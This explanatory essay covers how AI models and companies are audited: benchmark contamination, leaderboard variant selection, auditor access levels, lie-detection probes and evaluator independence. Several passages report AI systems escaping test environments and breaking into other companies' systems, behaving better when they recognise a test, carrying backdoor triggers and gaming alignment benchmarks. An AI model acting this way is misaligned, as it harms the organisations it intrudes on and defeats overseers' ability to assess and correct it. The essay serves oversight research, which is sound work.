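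Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three leading methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a benchmark. Across 25 models, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct. LLM Dataset Inference compares the benchmark with similar text that the model has certainly never seen. It did well when such text was available but raised false alarms when the text differed in style from the benchmark. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own comparison text, but most benchmarks are too small for it to do this properly. CoDeC gave similar scores to data a model had trained on and to closely matched data that its developers had held out.

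Access to the model also greatly affects how many questions a contamination test needs. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) presents several measures for detecting disguised contamination. Those that use the model's token probabilities were stable with 50 to 100 questions, while one that needs neither probabilities nor correct answers required about 1,000.

A detector that finds no leak may have checked too few questions to notice one. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives a formula for how many questions are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a leak, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number is roughly (2.49/(*αe*))², where *α* is the share of questions that leaked and *e* is the number of standard deviations by which a leak shifts a question's score on the detector. If 10% of the questions leaked and *e* is 0.5, the detector needs nearly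 2,500 questions. With 500 questions and the same *e*, it could reliably detect a leak only if about 22% or more of the questions had leaked.

The formula is a rough guide, since the numbers of questions it recommended proved unreliable in all nine experimental settings that had passed the researchers' validity checks. But it shows why "we found no evidence of contamination" is a weak claim unless the developer also states how large a leak its method could have found. Shihab and colleagues also found exact copies easier to detect than paraphrases, so a developer should state which kind it looked for.

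### Private questions, new questions and neutral hosts

If leaks are this hard to detect, it makes sense to prevent them. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that keeping the questions private closes only one of five routes for leaks.

| Route | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The questions reach the training data, in any wording. | Keep the questions private. |
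| Derivative | The model has read the published case reports that a private medical test uses. | Check the sources, and write questions that combine several of them. |
| Temporal | A question asks the model to predict a discovery that scientists made before its training ended. | Ask about matters that are still unresolved. |
| Distributional | A new word problem follows a familiar template. | Change the names and numbers, or add irrelevant details, and compare scores. |
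| Acquired | During the test, an AI agent finds the answer in a file or online. | Clean the files, cut off the internet and read the transcripts. |

Even cutting off internet access can fail. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Angulo and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's makers cannot guarantee protection against acquired answers in advance, so evaluators must record that protection for each run. No document in their audit dealt with all five routes, although their coders often disagreed about which routes applied.

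Private questions also require outsiders to trust whoever holds them, because readers can't check the questions for mistakes or judge whether they test what the benchmark's name suggests. The holder can publish a hash of the full set, to show later that nobody changed it, and some sample questions, as Zhang and colleagues did with 50 GSM1k problems. They had to send GSM1k problems to companies' online services to test closed models, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They also promised to release the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if open models did well enough.

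Test questions that are replaced regularly need less secrecy, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended. But readers must trust that each new version is about as hard as the last. The American mathematics competition AIME has new problems every year, but Anand notes that researchers found similar versions of several 2025 problems online before the contest. AIME also has only 30 questions a year, so a score of 80% has a standard error of about seven points. Software can produce endless variations by changing the numbers in a problem, but these cover only a small part of the subject.

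A neutral host can run every model itself, under the same settings, and publish the scores without showing anyone the questions. This takes control of the test away from developers, but readers then have to trust the host to treat all developers alike, and somebody has to pay for its work.

### Who owned FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record on it. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time, but did not disclose that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

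Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still completing, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others. It had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement.

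According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, an online discussion in which Epoch AI replied to critics. The Decoder also quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed OpenAI's score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on the holdout set.

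None of this shows that OpenAI cheated, but a company that owns a test's problems can benefit from them without training on them. Its engineers could use the problems to choose between checkpoints, improve a prompt, or decide which kinds of mathematics to train the model on. Rivals without the problems couldn't do the same. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done any of this, and until the disclosure they didn't know to ask.

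Afterwards, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. The holdout set gave Epoch AI some independent evidence, but not much, because a score of 25% on 50 problems has a standard error of about six percentage points. OpenAI kept ownership of all the problems and commissioned harder ones.

### Picking the best of many variants

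Even a test with no leaks can give an inflated score if a developer enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each is tested on a separate set of 500 questions, so that their scores have independent standard errors of 1.55 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard errors too high, as with repeated runs of one model. That is about 2.4 points, almost all of the invented developer's lead.

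| Equally good variants | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess with an error of 1.55 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

If all the variants answered the same 500 questions, some of the luck would be common to all their scores, so the excess would be smaller. If some variants really were better, the developer would be selecting partly for quality. Either way, testing the winner again on fresh questions and publishing only the new score removes the bias.

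### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

This kind of selection caused a public controversy in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard now called Arena. Its users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

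*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some developers tested several variants anonymously and didn't have to publish every score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none. The researchers disclosed that many of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

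To measure the effect of luck, they entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059. Their simulations suggested larger gains, but the reported sizes are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20.

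LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that LMArena's policy had been public since March 2024. It objects that the spread of ratings in the simulation was arbitrary. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. It also points out that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped.

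A developer who picks the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise, so the overlap doesn't answer the criticism. The published intervals, roughly 21 points either way, imply a standard error of about 11. At that stage of testing, the best of 27 equally good variants would appear about 20 points better than it is, which would correspond to winning 53% of contests against an equal. An error of 20 points is well short of 100, but it could move a model past several rivals.

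#### Unequal data and removals

Singh and colleagues also found that developers received very different amounts of Arena data. They estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while the developers of 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This matters because developers can train on users' prompts. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

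LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't carry over to the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on the two usually agree closely, but this may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but it doesn't reliably show how many rating points the data adds.

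The operators had also almost entirely stopped showing users 205 of the 243 models, although they officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the 205, 64% were open-weight or fully open. The rating method can compare two models that were never matched directly, provided that both were matched with enough of the same other models. Removing models leaves fewer of these shared matches and makes the remaining ratings less reliable.

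### Arena's rules since 2025

Llama 4 prompted some changes even before the study. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that an experimental version of its Maverick model reached second place on LMArena. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the model they could download. The public version gave shorter answers without the emojis and lively style that voters had seen.

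Under the rules Arena published on 30 April 2026, a developer that wants a model rated shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If it differs, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Developers also can't stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena has only partly followed the five recommendations that Singh and colleagues had made.

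| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers receive the results for unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing. |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Not adopted. Developers may test several, as capacity allows. |
| Remove equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted. Reasons for removal include age, availability, and cheaper and better alternatives. |
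| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often. |
| List every model removed | Adopted for all models retired from the voting. |

Arena also marks the rating of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. This reduces the bias, but the rules don't require Arena to discard the earlier votes. If a developer used 2,000 votes to help choose which version to release, and the rating combines them with 2,000 new ones, about half the bias remains.

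Arena could help readers judge the rest by publishing, beside each rating, how many private variants the developer tested first. Readers could then get a rough upper limit on how much luck had added to the rating by multiplying the standard error at the time of selection by the figure for that number of variants in the table above.

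## How much access an auditor needs

Anyone who votes on Arena or runs a benchmark through a company's online service sees only what the model writes. An auditor who wants to count attempts or look for leaked questions also needs run logs and training text, which companies normally keep private. Auditors and companies disagree about how much of this material an audit needs.

### Seven kinds of access

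With black-box access, an auditor can send prompts to a model and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the internal activity, which is the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it works on a prompt. Grey-box access covers anything in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each token. An auditor may also get to see data and documents, or talk to staff. For each kind of access, the table gives a question that an auditor can answer with it and one that they can't answer with it alone.

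| Access | Can answer | Can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | How many of the 500 questions does the model get right? | Would some secret phrase make it behave differently? |
| Output probabilities | Does the model find the benchmark's published order unusually likely, as it might after training on the file? | Did it train on reworded questions? |
| Internal activity | Does the activity resemble what researchers recorded when the model was lying? | Where did it learn to lie? |
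| Weights | Do they match the hash that the developer published? | How many other checkpoints did the developer test? |
| Fine-tuning | Can a little extra training bring back an ability that safety training suppressed? | Did the developer know this before release? |
| Training data | Do the 500 questions appear in it? | Did the developer train on this text and nothing else? |
| Internal documents and staff | How many attempts are in the logs, and who chose which one to publish? | Did anyone run a test without logging it? |

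Seeing the probabilities can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. An auditor who sees only its answers would have to ask the question about 320 times to estimate that figure to within five percentage points with 95% confidence (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²). If the answer is a single letter, an auditor who sees the probabilities can get the figure by asking once.

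Time and computing power limit what an auditor can do with any kind of access. An auditor can make little use of nine trillion tokens of training text if they have no computer large enough to search it, or only a week to do so.

### The argument that outputs are not enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, build on that paper in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They point out that auditors can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so their results depend on which ones they think of. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards).

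Backdoors are hard to find by prompting alone. Suppose that a three-word phrase triggers a hidden behaviour, and each word could be any of 50,000. That makes 125 trillion possible phrases, and an auditor sending 1,000 prompts a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model towards the behaviour, and use that to choose what to try next. This isn't guaranteed to find the trigger, but it is much more likely to work than guessing.

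Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

The evidence for white-box methods is less clear. Most of it comes from models with public weights, because outside evaluators had not yet tried these methods on closed models when Charnock and colleagues wrote. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a study in which lie detectors that used a model's internal activity did only slightly better than those that used its outputs.

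### Access levels for the EU's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to three standards mentioned in the Code.

| Level | The model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
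|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs only, but including earlier checkpoints, versions without safety training, and the model's written reasoning | The standing instructions, the safeguards, topics excluded from the training data, and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Also token probabilities, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Also a detailed description of how the company ran its tests | At least 20 working days | "State of the art" |
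| AL3 | Also full internal activity, and fine-tuning by methods the evaluator designs | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | "More innovative" |

At AL1, the invented developer could simply assert that it had tried 12 earlier checkpoints. An auditor at AL3 could check the internal reports for evidence of them. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe also includes controlled searches of the training data, which the auditor would need to count the leaked questions.

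Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to standards using their own reading of the Code, based on what companies had said publicly. Practice often fell short of even AL1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones, and may find only obvious problems.

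They doubt that one aspect of access can fully replace another. For example, an evaluator who has the entire dataset but only black-box access to the model would still find a backdoor very hard to detect. But they suggest that access to probabilities could partly make up for a short deadline, because the evaluator would need fewer samples. If some such trade-offs are possible, a company that won't open its model might offer something else instead.

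### Measuring what each resource is worth

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure these exchanges. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit has to find out, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error in the auditor's estimate.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that plays the part of the auditor. It takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. Train it on examples with known answers and test it on others.
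4. List the resources an auditor might lack, and pick several amounts of each.
5. Train and test a probe for every combination of these amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Join the combinations that have equal scores, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can trade one for the other.

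The experiments varied the probe's access, data and compute. Access was how far back from the model's output the probe could read, data was the number of queries, and compute was the number of parameters in the probe. Only a researcher with full access to the model and the correct answers can apply the framework, so it is useful for learning how much access auditors should ask for, but not for conducting an audit.

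#### Fairness gaps

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that output a yes or no, on artificial data about two groups. The fairness gap is the difference between the groups' average predictions, so a classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 15 percentage points. They varied the gap by penalising it when training some classifiers and rewarding it when training others. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

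More queries and a larger probe helped much more than a view of the model's internal activity. This makes sense because the gap in approval rates is a property of the outputs, so looking inside the model hardly helps an auditor who has asked about too few people. If approval rates are near 50% and the auditor simply compares them, the standard error of the gap is 50 points with two people from each group and 10 points with 50 people from each group.

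#### Manipulated answers

The manipulation task used 1,500 similar classifiers and a dishonest developer. For example, the auditor might ask about a rejected loan applicant, and the developer might report the model's response to a similar applicant it accepted. The probe used one query and the reported response to predict whether the response was genuine. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

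When the probe received only the model's yes-or-no decision, it scored about 0.5 however many queries it had. The score rose by an average of 0.08 when the probe also received the number behind the decision, by another 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. The layer nearest the input probably holds more information about which applicant the model was really processing.

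These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so many manipulated responses went undetected even with a full view. The task also assumes that the developer runs the model on the auditor's behalf. An auditor with a trusted copy of the weights could enter the applicant's details itself and compare the answers, so it wouldn't need a probe.

#### Lies by language models

The lie-detection task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. In recorded conversations, hidden instructions told each model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the hidden instructions.

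The table compares what each resource added in the three tasks.

| Task | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | 1 to 3 points lower | 4 to 10 points lower, if the probe was fairly large | 2 to 10 points lower |
| Manipulated answers (score) | About 0.19 higher in all | Helped up to about 100 queries per model | Little effect |
| Lies (score) | 0.13 higher with the layer nearest the output; at most 0.01 higher with each further layer | 0.17 higher without internal activity, 0.06 higher with it | At most 0.035 higher |

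A company that refused to reveal a model's internal activity could make up for most of the loss by supplying many more example conversations, at least for lies of this kind. With 100 conversations and no internal activity, the probe scored roughly 0.73. Using 3,000 conversations raised the score to 0.90, adding one internal layer to the original 100 raised it to 0.92, and doing both raised it to 0.98. The trade-off depends on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

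#### What the probes leave unsettled

The probes did much worse on lies unlike those in their training. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in one new setting, where the user stated a harmful intention and the model deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one. In this setting, adding internal activity made the probes slightly worse, and more training examples also lowered the average score on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the extra information let the probe learn details of one kind of lie. The probe may partly have learned to recognise a model that has instructions to deceive, which would be useless for catching one that lies unprompted.

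A real auditor is also unlikely to have thousands of replies already labelled as lies. The small classifiers took only five inputs and had three internal layers, so they are a poor guide to how auditors could catch manipulation in a language model. The contour charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it is, just as publishing the best of many variants inflates a leaderboard score.

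The experiments are good evidence that how much access an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. They don't support a general rule about how much access is enough, and the auditors in them had no access to training data or internal documents.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, tested access to training data in an "auditing game" where teams tried to work out a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model did not.

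This search was closer to a real investigation than training a probe on labelled lies, and the result supports Casper's view. But only a few teams competed, so the result may partly reflect their skill. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so the result also doesn't show which of them the team needed. This matters because a company might agree to let auditors search its data but not to hand over its weights.

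### Auditing the company as well as the model

An auditor with complete access to one model could still be wrong about the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the public model, but the company also has research models, internal tools and special versions for particular customers, some of them riskier.
- The company changes the instructions, filters or tools around the model after the audit.
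- Each part is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may assist with them when other software lets it use tools for hours.
- The public service is secure, but the company stores its weights carelessly. A thief could run the stolen model without any of the safeguards.

They therefore want auditors to examine the computing hardware and the company's governance as well as its models and software. Records of how a company uses its chips could reveal a large undisclosed training run. Interviews and decision records could show whether staff followed the company's own safety rules or felt pressure to skip them.

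Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. An evaluator who gets only the final checkpoint would be too late to catch them.

#### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show outsiders how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their own estimates and are very uncertain.

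| Level | Length and cost | What an outsider could believe | What might still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Standard tests of one system found no glaring problem. | Whatever the auditor took on the company's word, and anything outside that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own rules in the areas examined. | Unsampled areas, secret training runs and skilled fraud |
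| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company's claims hold even if it is trying hard to cheat. | Methods of evasion that even well-funded experts don't know about |

The levels are meant for claims about safety and security, but the invented benchmark score can show how they differ. At AAL-1, the auditor would rerun the 500 questions and accept the developer's account of how many checkpoints it had tried. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests, read a sample of the logs, and check that the model on sale is the one it examined. At AAL-3, monitoring throughout development would make it hard for the developer to hide extra attempts.

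Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

#### How far the comparison with financial audit holds

Companies already show their confidential accounts to financial auditors, which is good evidence that outsiders can inspect sensitive records without publishing them. Financial auditors check both particular figures and the internal controls that produced them, much as an AI auditor would check both a benchmark score and how the company logs its tests. Accountants also distinguish error from fraud, and on Brundage and colleagues' proposed scale, AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception.

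Brundage and colleagues also propose that an auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide. This would be valuable for AI because a company could no longer keep a clean report by refusing to hand over its worst results.

The comparison also has limits. Financial audits can fail, as they did at Enron and Wirecard, and the next section discusses auditors' dependence on large clients. More basically, accountants have detailed rules for calculating profit, but nobody has equivalent rules for determining whether a model is safe or reasons well. An AI auditor can check the arithmetic and still have no agreed standard for judging the developer's claim about the model.

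### When companies think outside assessment is useful

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, takes a narrower view in its report on third-party assessments. It regards them as a complement to a company's own safety work, with three uses. Assessors can confirm the company's tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods and reasoning, check the conclusions with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

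The Forum says outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near a threshold for dangerous capabilities, when the safeguards are new, or when a test needs specialised or classified knowledge. For models far from any threshold, it says "targeted confirmation may be sufficient". Assessors who repeat tests usually focus on results that are surprising, important for safety, or close to a threshold.

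This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it relies on the developer's own tests to measure how far a model is from a threshold. A developer whose tests are faulty might therefore conclude that it needs little outside help. The Forum's third use, supplying extra expertise, improves the developer's work without giving outsiders an independent check on it. The report also leaves out the wider audits of company practices that Brundage and colleagues want.

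#### Secrecy and security

The Frontier Model Forum warns that assessors may be unable to repeat a test exactly if sharing its methods would expose trade secrets or dangerous information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything: some information could help malicious people, and details of computing power and training are commercially sensitive.

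Some of these concerns are well founded. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model to remove its safeguards then has a dangerous model and a method for making others. Evaluators who work with several companies might also unintentionally carry ideas from one company to another.

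But most of these reasons justify controlling access rather than refusing it. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators run only approved operations. It can have them read documents on site, give them accounts that expire, and split the work so that no single evaluator sees everything. Secure arrangements can also protect the auditor's secrets. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from seeing the auditor's questions. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK AISI used secure chips to protect both sides, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

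A company's own researchers already work with much of this information, so a few vetted auditors probably add little to the risk. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, access like an employee's, so it evidently thinks the risk is manageable. Staff time is a bigger problem, especially for smaller companies, because someone has to set up these safeguards and answer the auditors' questions.

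### Testing without an agreement

Most outside researchers have no agreement with the companies whose models they test. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, acknowledges that some evaluations don't need one. For example, anyone can ask a chatbot 500 questions. But companies often deny unaffiliated researchers full access to their models and training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

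Even ordinary black-box testing can break a company's rules. Terms of service often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards or reverse-engineering the model, but a researcher has to try to bypass the safeguards to find out whether they work. To the company, this looks just like an attack. The company may suspend the researcher's account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against people who test their models in good faith, and not to close those people's accounts for it. A criminal could abuse this protection by claiming to be a researcher. Brundage and colleagues support a more limited version, which would protect only those who follow established good practice and would ensure that victims still have someone to hold liable. Conditions like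 these address much of that risk, but they have to be simple enough for a student with no lawyer to meet.

Researchers who find a problem also need somewhere to report it. In computer security, many companies pay bounties for such reports. Longpre and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2025, with a standard report form, programmes open to outsiders, and a central body to pass reports on. The central body would be useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. A good report would give the exact prompts, the model version and, because a model's answers vary, how often the problem occurred, such as 14 times in 50 tries.

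These schemes cover only what the public can reach. *Who checks what AI can do?* (Holz, *Science*, 2026) discusses research models that had recently broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed these incidents themselves. Outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened, and a safe harbour would not have given them one.

### Access and evidence

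In September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let outside evaluators see their operations, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* asked how to make sure the results would be useful. Access gives an auditor the opportunity to collect evidence, but the auditor may lack the time, methods or permission to do so.

In August 2026, three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe this as the only outside investigation. The researchers had more access than other outsiders, but they could not query the main model involved. They could address only seven questions, which both sides had agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

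Even unlimited access would not give auditors a reliable way to judge risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. If a model does well on a company's alignment benchmarks, an auditor could read every document in the company and still not know whether training made the model safer or taught it to game the benchmarks. The lie-detection experiments illustrate this problem on a small scale, because a probe with full access was nearly perfect on familiar lies but useless on some others.

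Cotra wants the evidence about risk to be public so that other people can judge it. Anthropic thinks some of it has to stay secret, and that evaluators should publish evidence and reasoned conclusions on the public's behalf. If so, the public would rely heavily on what evaluators put in their reports. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report it. Leon Staufer and colleagues have proposed "audit cards", which would at least state what access the auditor had.

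For the invented benchmark, a useful report would state that the auditor had searched all nine trillion tokens for exact and reworded copies and found 31 questions, had counted 13 scored checkpoints in the logs, and could not tell whether anyone had deleted others. A customer would learn very little from a report that the auditor "had full access and found no concerns".

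## Who the auditors are and on what terms they work

An auditor with full access may still go easy on the company that granted it. AI companies choose most of the outsiders who work inside them and set many of the conditions, so readers need to know who the auditors were, who paid them, and what the company could stop them from examining or publishing.

Most of the organisations in this section are small and specialised. Besides METR and Apollo Research, they include Transluce, a non-profit that studies the behaviour of AI models; Redwood Research, which works on AI safety; and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside neural networks. Larger firms, such as the consultancy Accenture, are also entering the field. Until 2026, auditors usually tested models from outside. OpenAI has let other organisations try early checkpoints since GPT-4, and before GPT-5 it arranged outside tests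 of deception, long autonomous tasks and cyberattacks, among other things.

### How a company can influence an honest auditor

A company can get a more favorable report without falsifying anything. It can choose an auditor with a record of mild conclusions, and pay it well. It can agree only to questions whose answers it expects to like, or allow too little time for the hard ones. It can take awkward evidence out of the report, offer the auditor's staff jobs, and decide whether to hire the auditor again. The two sides never have to discuss any of this, because auditors can work out what the company would prefer.

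Financial auditors and medical researchers have faced the same pressures for much longer. The financial rules in the table are for public companies in the United States, and several date from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed.

| What the company might control | Financial audit | Medical research |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | A committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires and pays the auditor. A separate oversight board inspects audit firms. | Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, but journals make authors disclose this. |
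| Scope | Professional standards set a minimum. | Researchers register what they will measure before the trial starts. |
| Time | An auditor who can't gather enough evidence can refuse to give an opinion. | The trial plan sets the length, and an independent committee often advises on stopping early. |
| The report | The company can't edit the auditor's opinion. | Medical editors advise authors to avoid contracts that let a sponsor interfere with publication. |
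| Jobs | Members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior finance post at the client. | Authors disclose recent employers and payments. |
| Invitations back | A company that changes its auditor must disclose recent disagreements with the old one. | There is no general rule, and many researchers need the same sponsors for their next study. |

These rules reduce the pressure on auditors but don't remove it, because the client still pays them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so the firm had a lot to lose by upsetting this one client. Congress later restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

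Dependence on large clients may be a worse problem in AI than in accounting, even for evaluators who take no money. An accounting firm with 500 clients can survive losing one. An evaluator who studies the most capable models has perhaps half a dozen companies to work with, and if one of them refuses access, the evaluator can no longer study a large part of the subject.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has written a standard for this work called AEF-1. Its 19 or so pages set minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency, and include a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes or describes four of its provisions on independence:

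- Section 2.2, on control: the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.4, on conflicts in general: the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- Section 2.4(3), on ownership: the evaluator must disclose equity stakes, including one held by a competitor of the company under test.
- Section 2.4(5), on employment: the evaluator must answer whether any staff on the project "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

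The standard thus forbids control by the company under test, but asks evaluators only to disclose most other conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers decide how far to discount a report, but doesn't reduce the conflict itself.

In practice, the standard serves as a common form for recording what happened on access and transparency. METR included the checklist in a May 2026 report on frontier risks. Transluce has promised to document the conditions of its next project in the same way.

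The forum asked for more in an open letter of 18 September 2026, after several chief executives had said they favoured embedded evaluators, who work for a time inside a developer's offices and systems. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

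1. Independence. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. Several viewpoints. A company should bring in more than one organisation, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Transparency. Evaluators should publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and speak freely to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time and for particular reasons, such as trade secrets, privacy and security.
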